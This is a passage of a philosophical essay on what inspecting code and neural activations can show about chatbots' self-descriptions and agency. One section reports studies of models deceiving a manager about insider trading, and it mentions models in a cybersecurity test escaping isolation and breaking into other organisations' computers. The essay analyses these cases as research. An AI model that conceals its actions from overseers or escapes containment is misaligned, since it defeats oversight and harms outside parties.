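A pocket calculator adds correctly even though somebody could have written its program, and a chess program can beat the person who wrote it. These examples weaken one possible defense of the argument, that programs are different because somebody could have written them.

An explanation undermines an attribution when the attributed fact plays no part in it. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees, an explanation of how its liquid expands as the room warms makes the reading more credible, because a colder room would have produced a lower one. But if the thermometer is a stage prop with its line painted at 20, the reading gives no reason to think the room is at 20 degrees, even though it may well be.

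Julia's "I'm female" is like the painted line if it came from a stored list. Finding it there would show that the sentence isn't evidence of Julia's gender, but not that it is false. An inspector would need another fact to show that, such as Julia having no body. Julia's statements about its age were more like the working thermometer. An inspector who found the instruction that subtracts the starting date from today's date would have more reason to trust the answer. A programmer could easily have explained either answer, so being easy to explain can't be what makes one of them worthless.

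Block's principle about echoes applies to Julia but not to a traveller reading from a phrase book, though both use sentences that others wrote. When the traveller tells a Hungarian doctor that she is a woman, she picks that sentence over the one for men because she is a woman. Julia also chose among several replies, but as far as anyone can tell, every definite answer on its list was a woman's, so its choice could change the wording but not the sex it claimed.

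Code can also refute a claim that a program has some capacity, by showing what the program would do in conversations nobody has tried. Weizenbaum compares ELIZA to a foreigner who understands only the first two words of "I am very unhappy these days" but wants to seem interested, and so asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The question would be just as fluent if the words after "I am" were nonsense. Someone who thought ELIZA had understood the user's unhappiness was relying on the words that the program copies without using their meaning.

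### Looking inside a trained network

A language model has no list of replies to search. The same program could run a model that called itself a woman or one that called itself a man, because the difference would be in the weights or in the text the model receives.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the ordinary code that surrounds a model, assembles its prompts, keeps track of information and calls other software. An inspector can still read a harness much as Foner read Colin. It is the natural place to look for a system prompt that gives the model a name and a sex.

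To learn about the weights, researchers usually study the activations they produce. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. A researcher might record a model's activations on thousands of texts about women and thousands about men, then train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information about which gender a text describes, but the model may not use it.

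To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change its activations, as in the experiments with injected thoughts. They treat a pattern of activations as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and either push the activations in that direction or remove the part of them that lies along it.

A good probe does not guarantee a successful intervention. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which examines how models represent people's motives, reports that the direction from its probe was unusable for intervention. A direction calculated by subtracting average activations worked better, though its effects stayed specific only when the push was small. *It's How You Ask* (2026), however, used a direction from a probe in a small Llama model to move the model's writing towards a style associated with women, and the model hedged more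 and expressed more uncertainty.

The clearest of these results about gender comes from models that process images. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), researchers showed models ambiguous pictures of people at work and made them choose between "male" and "female". Removing an internal direction for "female" reduced the number of "female" answers, and adding it increased them, up to about 97 per cent in one model. A random change of the same size did neither, so the effect didn't come simply from damaging the model. The direction helped determine which sex the model assigned to the people in the pictures and had nothing to do with the sex of the model itself.

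Researchers have also looked for directions behind a model's persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes one associated with the default helpful-assistant persona. A model's position along it is "somewhat fragile". Users can deliberately push the model away from the assistant's end, and certain ordinary conversations make it drift.

### Jane, an English teacher

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined what changes inside a model when it takes on a persona. The study used Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model with public weights, in three settings. In the first, the model answered as the usual assistant. In the second, the system prompt told it that it was one of four characters: an English teacher named Jane, a janitor named Jamy, a factory robot, or a dog named Poppy. In the third, it wrote a story with characters.

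For the assistant and the four characters, the researchers started with 100 everyday messages and wrote 75 versions of each. In each version, the user expressed one of 25 emotions toward the model, themselves or somebody else. Adding 5,000 requests for stories brought the total to 42,500 samples. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into components called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable topic or manner.

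Danilov and colleagues examined features at three depths in the network, both at the point where the user's message ends and the reply begins and at the words "you" and "I". To learn what each feature did, they amplified and suppressed it while the model answered 12 test prompts. Another language model then described how the resulting 72 texts differed from normal ones, and the researchers inspected its descriptions by hand. They discarded features that were rarely active, were about equally active in every setting, or had no consistent effect. At the points between messages, they also discarded features that depended on the exact wording of the instructions. This left 108 features at the first depth, 225 at the second and 196 at the third.

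At the middle depth, the model's answers as the assistant shared 44 features with its answers as a character, but only 7 with stories. Deeper in the network, the characters had more features for their own subjects, such as teaching or dogs. When the researchers amplified any one of four features at the first depth, the model might stop speaking as the character and, as the assistant, discuss how to play it. Three of the four had this effect even after the character had replied.

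If Jane said "I am a woman", much of the assistant's usual activity would still be going on while the system produced those words. This is some evidence that the assistant is playing Jane, rather than that Jane is a separate speaker who has replaced it. The researchers also found the main pattern in a larger Llama model.

Part of the overlap may come from the user's messages. Two-thirds of those sent to the characters were identical to messages the assistant received, while the requests for stories were quite different. Rewording the instructions helps rule out features that merely follow a phrase, but the story requests still differ from the other messages. The study also can't isolate gender, because it did not compare Jane with an otherwise identical male character.

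### Finding "female" in a model

Any model that can translate a novel has to track which characters are women. Researchers should therefore expect to find a representation of "female" in every competent model, including one that always generates a denial when asked whether it has a gender.

The same caution applies to features that become active when someone asks a model about itself. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and listed the most active features that were not also active for a question about the weather. One is active on text that refers to a robot or an AI as "she", "her" or "his". Others are active on text about ghosts and souls, service work, and people who reply "I'm fine" without meaning it.

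The feature about pronouns may be active even if the model doesn't represent itself as gendered. *Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that a model may use features for emotions while telling someone that it has no emotions. Similarly, a feature for machines called "she" may be active because the model is about to explain that it isn't one of them. Another feature on the list is associated with statements that machines lack human qualities.

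An intervention can change how a model describes itself without showing whether the description is true. When the researchers strongly suppressed a feature connected with assistants and asked the model who it was, it answered that it was a person who was there to help. Suppressing the feature had changed the model's self-description but had not turned the model into a person. Likewise, a researcher who found a direction that made a model say "I am female" would know a cause of the sentence but still not know whether it was true.

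### Representation or look-up

Some sceptics deny that language models work by representing anything. They think a model is closer to Block's table of conversations, with some randomness in the choice of entries. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest treating this view as the null hypothesis, which investigators should assume until the evidence rules it out.

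The hypothesis has some support. Neural networks can learn the labels of millions of items even when researchers have assigned the labels at random, which is possible only by memorizing them. Lawsuits against OpenAI document language models reproducing long passages of copyrighted text word for word. Millière and Buckner compare this to a student who finds the answers to a test online, but they conclude that models do more than retrieve text, because they can also combine patterns flexibly into something new.

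A rough calculation with figures from Millière and Buckner supports this. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion weights and learned from 2 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each weight takes 16 bits, a common format, the model has about half a bit of storage per token. Shieber estimated that an English word carries about 5 bits, so the model can't have kept all of its training text word for word. It could still have kept a great many passages, and a sceptic could say that it looks up fragments and joins them together.

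Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that look-up fails to explain some of what models do and that representations drive at least part of their behaviour. Researchers in machine learning often call any state between a network's input and its output a representation, which would make this claim trivial. Yetman therefore sets out four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent some feature of the world or of the input:

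- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it enables behaviour related to the feature that still works when circumstances change slightly.
- The state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

"Information" has its mathematical meaning here. The information that a state R carries about a feature z is

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z)

where H(R) measures how unpredictable R is, and H(R|z) measures how unpredictable it remains, on average, for someone who knows z. If knowing z is no help in predicting R, the two are equal and the information is zero.

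Yetman adds the other conditions because carrying information is an easy condition to meet. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, and also about the ink the printer had in stock. Someone who finds their way with the map uses only the information about the streets, so for that person the map represents only the streets.

By these conditions, even a scripted program can have representations. Julia, for example, used its map of a mud both to walk around and to give directions. Julia always walked to a room, although it could have jumped straight there, partly because walking confirmed that the rooms were still connected as before. The map plausibly meets all four conditions. The stored line "I'm female" fails the first because it carries no information about Julia's sex.

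For a language model, probes can test Yetman's first condition, and interventions can test whether a state affects behaviour. In the study of ambiguous pictures, the direction for "female" does well on both tests as a representation of the people in the pictures.

Yetman takes no position on whether models represent the world or only features of text, or on whether their representations amount to beliefs. A reader can accept the argument and still doubt that any model has beliefs about its own sex, but can't dismiss a model's statements about itself by assuming that every sentence must be a copy of something a person once wrote.

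### Four ways to produce "I am female"

The same three words can come from very different causes, and an inspector has to look in a different place for each.

| What produced the sentence | Where an inspector would find it | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A stored line | The script | Deleting or editing the line |
| A system prompt | The prompt, or the harness that supplies it | Changing "woman" to "man" in the prompt |
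| Fine-tuning | The training examples, and a comparison of the weights' behaviour before and after | Using the earlier weights or training again on other examples |
| The user's framing | The conversation itself | Rewording the user's message |

A stored line is usually easy to find by searching the script, but the search can fail if the script contains only a template. In an ELIZA-like program described by the computer scientist Mark Humphrys, one possible answer to a remark that begins "You are" is "i know i am (y) dont rub it in". The program replaces (y) with whatever the user typed next. Someone who types "You are female" may therefore get the reply "i know i am female dont rub it in", though the word "female" is not in the template.

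If a system prompt led the model to produce the sentence, the weights alone won't explain it, but an inspector who has the prompt can change one word and ask again. Without the prompt, an inspector who could read the activations might find signs that the model was playing a character. Those signs wouldn't show who had assigned the character, or whether its sex was in the instructions or the model had guessed it from a name such as Jane.

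Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case of an assistant that talks as a woman. The model will then answer as a woman even if the system prompt is blank. To trace that answer to fine-tuning, the inspector needs a copy of the model from before it was fine-tuned. If that copy answers differently under the same conditions, fine-tuning caused the difference.

The next check is whether the sentence occurs in the training examples. If it occurs a thousand times, the model's answer is hardly better than a stored line. But if the model says it is female only because it learned to talk as a woman about other things, nobody supplied that answer, and it depends on a wider pattern in the weights. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) suggests that, to the extent a model has a "self", it is the assistant character that training after the first stage mainly shapes.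 Someone who accepts this has more reason to treat a fine-tuned answer as being about the model than to treat an answer that disappears when the prompt is removed that way. The developers still chose the character, much as Mauldin did.

The user can also cause the answer without meaning to. If someone writes "Speaking as one woman to another, do you ever get tired of this?", a model may go along with the assumption and reply as a woman, even if neither the system prompt nor the fine-tuning examples mention sex. Users can expose the cause without the developer's help by starting a new conversation and writing "as one man to another" instead. In a long conversation the framing may be harder to spot, because it can build up from many small hints.

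These causes often work together. A system prompt affects a model's answers only because the model was trained to follow instructions, and a user's framing affects some models more than others. An inspector who asks for "the" cause is therefore looking for the factor that made the difference while the others stayed the same. Similarly, a fire investigator names a dropped match as the cause, even though the fire also needed oxygen.

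### Where inspection runs out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a proof that no general method can work out from a program's code how it will behave. More exactly, if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

An example shows the idea of the proof. If a checker could tell whether any given program would ever print "I am female", it could also tell whether any given program would ever finish. We could switch off the program's output and add an instruction at the end to print that sentence, and the new program would print it only if the original one finished. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell whether a program will finish for all programs, so the checker can't exist.

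This theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. Foner could still understand how Colin answers a question about robots. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a language model with a limit on the length of its conversations, because somebody could in principle test every possible conversation. In practice there are too many to test, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens.

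Rice's theorem also applies only to what programs compute, not to how they are built. A text search can settle whether a script contains the line "I'm female", for example. The theorem is therefore a greater problem for someone who reads code to predict what a program will do than for someone who, like Block, wants to know how the program produces its replies.

Secrecy is often a more serious obstacle than mathematics. Millière and Buckner note that little official information is available about GPT-4, including its training text. Danilov and colleagues worked with Gemma partly because it was one of the most modern models with official sparse autoencoders. Outsiders who want to understand a closed model often have to study an open one and hope that the two are similar, as Foner did with Colin. Even the two open models that Danilov and colleagues studied responded differently when users expressed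 strong emotions. Gemma sometimes adopted a theatrical manner immediately, while Llama drifted into it over several turns.

An inspector with full access to a model still needs to observe how it behaves to understand what is inside, because features don't come with labels. Danilov and colleagues named the features they found by observing how the text changed, and a researcher who trains a probe for gender starts from texts that people have already sorted.

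The labels researchers give to directions in a model's activations can also be misleading. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports an experiment on language models that recommend books and films. The researchers calculated a "gender" direction from prompts for women and prompts for men, then removed it from the activations. This made the recommendations for women and men differ more. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) discusses an earlier finding by Ravfogel and colleagues that changing gender inside GPT-2-XL while it completed biographies could also change the person's profession. A direction labelled "gender" may therefore also carry the model's associations between gender and work, which researchers can discover only by reading what the model writes.

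## What it takes to show that a system is an agent

The word "agent" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. An estate agent acts on behalf of a client, while a free agent acts on her own aims. When Foner wrote about Julia in 1993, software companies were selling programs as agents in the first sense, and he thought most of them didn't deserve the name. One of these programs, Magnet, was essentially a tool for finding files. When a journalist typed a folder's name with the wrong capitalization, Magnet silently moved everything it had found to the trash.

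### Foner's nine criteria

To separate real agents from impostors, Foner lists nine things to consider and then checks Julia against them.

| Criterion | What it involves | How Julia did | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting on its own initiative | Mapped the mud unasked | The program |
| Personalizability | Learning and remembering what each user wants | Remembered email addresses and avoided players who had attacked it | The program |
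| Discourse | A two-way exchange about what each side wants and can do | Kept track of only one or two exchanges, which was enough in a mud | Both |
| Risk and trust | Users trust it enough, given what a mistake would cost | Mistakes cost players very little | The users |
| Domain | A setting that suits it | A world made of text, where people also appeared only as text | The setting |
| Graceful degradation | Still doing part of the job after a misunderstanding | Its misunderstandings were usually obvious and harmless | Both |
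| Cooperation | Working out the task together, almost as equals | Foner gives no separate verdict | Both |
| Anthropomorphism | Seeming human, which is optional | Its human manner showed players how to deal with it | The users |
| Expectations | Users expect only what it can deliver | Players in a playful world didn't expect much reliability | The users |

Foner considers Julia an agent mainly because it was autonomous. Julia spent most of its time on what he calls a "private agenda", walking around the mud and mapping it. It had to do this in advance because no player who wanted directions would have waited while it explored. Julia paused for a second or two between moves to avoid overloading the server, so visiting 1,605 rooms would have taken between half an hour and an hour even if it never retraced a step.

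ELIZA also seemed human, but Foner thinks nobody could call it an agent, because it had no useful task, users couldn't personalize it, and it did nothing on its own initiative. He was probably wrong about personalization, since users could add rules in its teaching mode, but ELIZA still did nothing until someone typed. Foner also rules out an automatic transmission, which acts without waiting for instructions but can't discuss the job with the driver.

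Several of the criteria describe the people and the setting more than the program. If someone moved Julia's code, unchanged, from a mud to the control room of a nuclear reactor, it would do much worse on risk, domain and expectations. Foner's list is therefore partly a guide to when it makes sense to delegate a task. A person in a job that doesn't suit her is still an agent in the sense that she acts on her own aims, and autonomy is the most important criterion for that kind of agency.

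Mauldin could have changed "female" to "male" in all of Julia's replies without changing any entry in the table. Foner considers one of Julia's statements about itself, its denial that it was a program, but he counts it as a risk to users and not as evidence of agency.

Even the private agenda is weaker evidence of agency than it sounds. A program that visited the same rooms from an ordered list its author had typed in would have left the same trail through the MUD, so the trail can't show whether Julia was trying to map anything.

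### The mouse and the thermostat

Other researchers in the 1990s required much less than Foner did. *Agents without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, compares six definitions from that decade. The loosest, from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, calls anything an agent if people can view it as sensing its environment and acting on it. A thermostat qualifies, since it senses the temperature and switches a heater on and off.

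*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent more strictly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A company that sets its prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if someone widened the pipe.

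Their simplest example is a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. A mouse that heads right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

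and one that heads left gets it with probability 0.3.

Suppose an observer watches the mouse head right a thousand times. A clockwork mouse that can only head right would produce the same record, so the observer has to change something to tell the two apart. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left once it has learned this. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it heads for, it will also learn to head left, because that is now the best way to reach the right. The clockwork mouse will head right in both cases.

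An experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by giving it the same amount of cheese wherever it ends up. A mouse that wants cheese will then stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. But if the experimenter records the mouse's position but not the cheese, the same procedure will wrongly suggest that the mouse wants to be on the right. Someone studying a chatbot could make this mistake by measuring how long users stay but not how they rate its replies.

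The thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

Julia probably passes the test for some of its behavior and fails it for the rest. If a player rebuilt an exit so that "north" led somewhere new, Julia could discover this by walking that way and then take a different route to deliver its messages. But if players had started to avoid Julia whenever it said it was female, it would have kept saying so until Mauldin changed the line. He did change its answers about its age, after the true ones revealed in the Loebner contest that it was a program. The system that adapted these statements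 was Julia and Mauldin together.

The definition concerns what a system would do, so it can help either to change the system's environment and watch how it responds, or to read its code and work out how it would respond. For a thermostat, looking at the wiring is quicker than running the experiment.

Language models are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, software rewards a program for good results and adjusts it to get more of them. Kenton and colleagues count this training process as an agent but generally not the finished program, which stops adapting when training ends. A language model's weights also stay fixed while people use it. However, if a user tells a competent model that a command which used to save files now deletes them, the model will stop using the command. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents for much the same reason, since people usually change their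 behavior when they learn that its consequences have changed.

### Recovering a map from directions

Someone could have drawn much of Julia's map without opening its files by asking it for directions from every room to every other. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *General agents contain world models*, that any system that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Anyone who can give the system goals and see what it does can recover this model, even if the system's weights are secret.

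The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, such as the rooms of a mud. The agent always knows which state it is in, has at least two possible actions, and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads to a particular state never changes. A goal can have up to n steps, for example cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, it must succeed at least 90 per cent as often as a perfect agent.

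Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result, and let P̂ be the estimate recovered from the agent's behaviour. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is one half and the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. For goals of up to 5,001 steps, it is off by at most 0.01.

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent a series of bets. For example, a door in a mud might lead to the library 70 per cent of the time and to the cellar otherwise. The experimenter tells the agent to go through the door 100 times, coming back after each try, and to reach the library either more than r times or at most r times. The agent's actions show which result it is aiming for. If r is 20, a good agent will aim for more than 20, and if r is 90, it will aim for at most 90. As r increases, the agent switches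 from one aim to the other at about 70, and from this the experimenter learns the probability that the door leads to the library.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

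No similar result holds for an agent whose goals are all one action away. Such an agent can be perfect while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work. A scripted chatbot's task is roughly like this, since it only needs a suitable reply to the latest message. *General Agents Contain World Models* covers only agents that see all of their surroundings. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and shows that the agent can be less general than the original theorem required.

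Here the outputs clearly reveal something about what is inside a system, but this would not satisfy Block. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works, so it would also apply to a gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and history. The experimenter could recover the probabilities from the table's behaviour just as well. "Contains a world model" therefore means only that the system contains the information. Richens and colleagues say their proof doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

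The proof also does not show whether the agent has any goals of its own, because the experimenter supplies all the goals. An agent that did nothing until someone gave it a goal could satisfy every assumption.

### A secret number that nobody chose

Deceptive output alone doesn't show that a system has aims of its own, though people often take it as a sign because a lie seems to need a motive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) starts with a program that flips two coins. One determines whether the program trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it admits this. A quarter of the time, the program trades and doesn't admit it, but nobody would say it was trying to deceive anyone.

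Shkolnikov identifies four mistaken inferences that people draw from deceptive-looking output:

- A model reports an earlier choice, so it must have made that choice earlier.
- A model gives a false answer, so it must have preferred that answer to the true one.
- A model prefers a false answer, so it must prefer it because the answer will mislead someone.
- A model follows a deceptive strategy, so it must have come up with the strategy itself.

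He tested each of these on two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. To test the inference about earlier choices, he showed a model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly, and had it answer only "DONE". He later asked which option it had chosen, and the answers were spread across all ten.

A transcript of this game looks the same as one in which a person really picks a number and keeps it secret. The difference lies in how the model works, since the text so far completely determines the internal state of a model with fixed weights. Every run had the same text up to "DONE", so the model was in the same state every time and could not have secretly chosen 3 in one run and 7 in another. The answers differed only because, after the question, the software picked one at random from the likely ones.

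The models' answers reliably matched a secret choice when the text already contained one. When the instructions stated that the choice was option 8, the models assigned that answer about 99.9 per cent of the probability. When Shkolnikov had the software pick an option at random and add it to the text, the models' later answers matched it about 99 per cent of the time. The same caution applies when a model's output states that it has been female since the conversation began. Unless earlier text or the model's training settled the matter, the answer may not have existed before the question was asked.

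To test whether false answers reveal a preference, Shkolnikov gave the models a log of equipment faults and asked questions such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. He measured the probability of each answer before the software picked one at random. In most cases the software could not have picked a false answer, because it first discards unlikely words. In the remaining cases, about one answer in five was false, including some where the true answer had the higher probability.

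The evidence for a real deceptive mechanism comes from a game about share trading. The model plays Alpha, an automated trading system that has bought shares after a tip about a secret merger. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it had inside information, and the model can admit this or conceal it. In one version Amy already knows about the tip, so a denial can't mislead her. The preference for concealing the tip was stronger when Amy did not know about it than when she did, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. The size of this effect depended heavily on the wording. For Gemma it was 59 points when "yes" meant admitting the tip, but only 8 points when the question was reversed. Unlike the coins, though, both models preferred different answers depending on what Amy knew.

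Shkolnikov then ran an experiment close to Kenton and colleagues' experiment with the mouse. He told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximize returns, and varied whether concealing the tip would save the profits or lose them. If the models were pursuing profit, the objective should have made them conceal more when concealment saved the profits and less when it lost them. Instead, the objective increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 points in Gemma and by 9 and 4 points in Qwen. The models seem to have learned how greedy traders talk, rather than to be working out what would make money. However, they also did poorly on questions testing whether they understood the change in payoffs. A mouse that hasn't noticed that the cheese has moved will also keep heading right, so the result doesn't settle whether the models were pursuing profit.

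The last experiment tested where the strategy came from. Some prompts gave Alpha a reason to conceal the tip, and others also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this instruction increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so a motive alone was far from enough to produce the same behaviour. When the models concealed the tip without being told how, they might have learned to do so from their training text.

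Shkolnikov concludes that deceptive behaviour can be evidence of a deceptive mechanism, but that even a proven mechanism would not show that a model is an agent. He defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. In all his experiments, the prompt or the training could have supplied the objective. He makes the same point about an incident in July 2026, in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their intended isolation and broke into other organizations' computers. The test's instructions had given the models their objective, and the surrounding software kept prompting them to continue. He regards the incident as strong evidence of what the models can do, but not of malice or an aim of their own.

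### Aims that come from somewhere else

People's aims have outside causes too. Hunger evolved, parents teach children to care about honesty, and a nurse may spend all day pursuing goals that a hospital set. If an aim belonged to a system only when nothing outside produced it, people would have no aims of their own.

Shkolnikov intends a looser standard than this. He accepts that bacteria and the Venus flytrap can have agency, because lasting internal states and biological objectives organize their behaviour, and their surroundings do not fully specify those states. But the flytrap did not choose its objectives. Natural selection shaped it over millions of years, much as training shapes a model over weeks, and it is hard to see why an objective from natural selection should belong to the flytrap if one from training could never belong to a model.

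An aim's source seems to matter less than what happens to the aim after a system acquires it. A woman who learned honesty from her parents stays honest after they die and in jobs they never imagined, and she makes sacrifices for it. An actor playing a man who wants revenge drops that aim when the play ends. By this standard, Alpha's aim of making a profit isn't the model's own, because deleting one sentence from the prompt removes it. A tendency that training left in the weights might be the model's own if it persisted when the instructions changed, led the model to try different means when the old ones stopped working, and sometimes prevailed over users' requests.

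By this standard, a soldier who marches north because an officer told him to is still an agent, since he has his own reasons for obeying, such as loyalty or fear of punishment. A model that adopts whatever goal the prompt contains might similarly have one lasting aim, to do what it is told. That would be a modest kind of agency, and the experiments with Alpha were not designed to detect it.

Shkolnikov's argument is stronger as a point about evidence than as a definition. We would expect a model playing a trader whose instructions reward deception to deceive Amy whether or not the model has a lasting aim. To find a lasting aim, researchers would have to vary the instructions and see what stays the same, or look for a cause in the weights that works across many prompts.

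### Agents because people treat them as agents

Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another when they interact, and that it can change with the observer and the situation. They therefore think it is a mistake to look for agency inside a model. They use an account by the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that other people praise or blame the agent, expect it to give reasons, and treat it as having rights and duties.

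All six of the 1990s definitions that Timaite and Castelle examine include some flexibility, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any accountability, because under it agents may have to return favours. Foner's list, which is not among the six, is closer to Timaite and Castelle's view than most of those definitions are, because he expects a user and an agent to agree on something like a contract.

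Timaite and Castelle suggest judging whether an AI system is an agent in their sense by asking whether people would blame it for a failure, whether it could answer for what it did, and whether people would give it a gift and expect one in return. They think such questions still sound absurd for current systems. The questions sounded less absurd in the mud, where players gave Julia pennies and it thanked them, remembered how much each had given, and sold them quotations for a penny each. When a player named Johann attacked Julia and then apologized, it refused to talk to him. It could ignore troublemakers for days, though a bribe of about a hundred pennies usually ended the quarrel.

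But when something went wrong, a person had to answer for it. Foner once gave a coin to Xeglon, a program related to Julia, which then reported that he had given it nothing. He told Xeglon to pass on a complaint to its builder, a player named Elthar. The next day Xeglon delivered Elthar's explanation that the mud credited all of Xeglon's money to the player who owned the program, so Xeglon always registered a balance of zero. On a larger scale, when users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse on Twitter in 2016, Microsoft took Tay offline and apologized.

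Other philosophers accept that the social setting matters but still treat agency as something a program can have. Symons and Abumusab, whose account Timaite and Castelle discuss, worry that a definition based on adult human thought would exclude children. They propose a minimal kind of agency that has several dimensions, depends on context, and does not require intentions or mental representations. Julia would do well on some dimensions of this kind, such as taking part in conversation, and badly on others, such as explaining its conduct. Timaite and Castelle object that this account still makes agency a property of an individual. But the account has the advantage that people can be wrong about whether a system is an agent.

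If being an agent consists in being treated as one, it is harder to say that people can be mistaken about whether a system is an agent. Timaite and Castelle say that language models are agents only for the researchers who study their scheming and deception. They also warn that companies may call their products agents so that the software gets the blame for failures. This warning makes sense only if some attributions of agency are better than others. Timaite and Castelle can say that this one is unjust because it lets the people who built the system escape responsibility. That is a good reason not to call the software an agent, but it doesn't show whether the software was pursuing an aim.

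The relational view can justify some attributions as well as explain why people make them. A club makes someone its treasurer by treating her as its treasurer, and a society could make a program accountable in a similar way, through law and insurance. California has both granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to operate. These decisions changed what the cars were allowed to do, but not how they steered. People can make a system accountable, but they can't give it an aim just by treating it as having one, at least in the sense that Kenton and colleagues test for, because that depends on what the system would do if its actions had different effects. Barry treated Julia for 13 days as someone who might come to want him, which explains much of what he wrote but did not give Julia any wishes.
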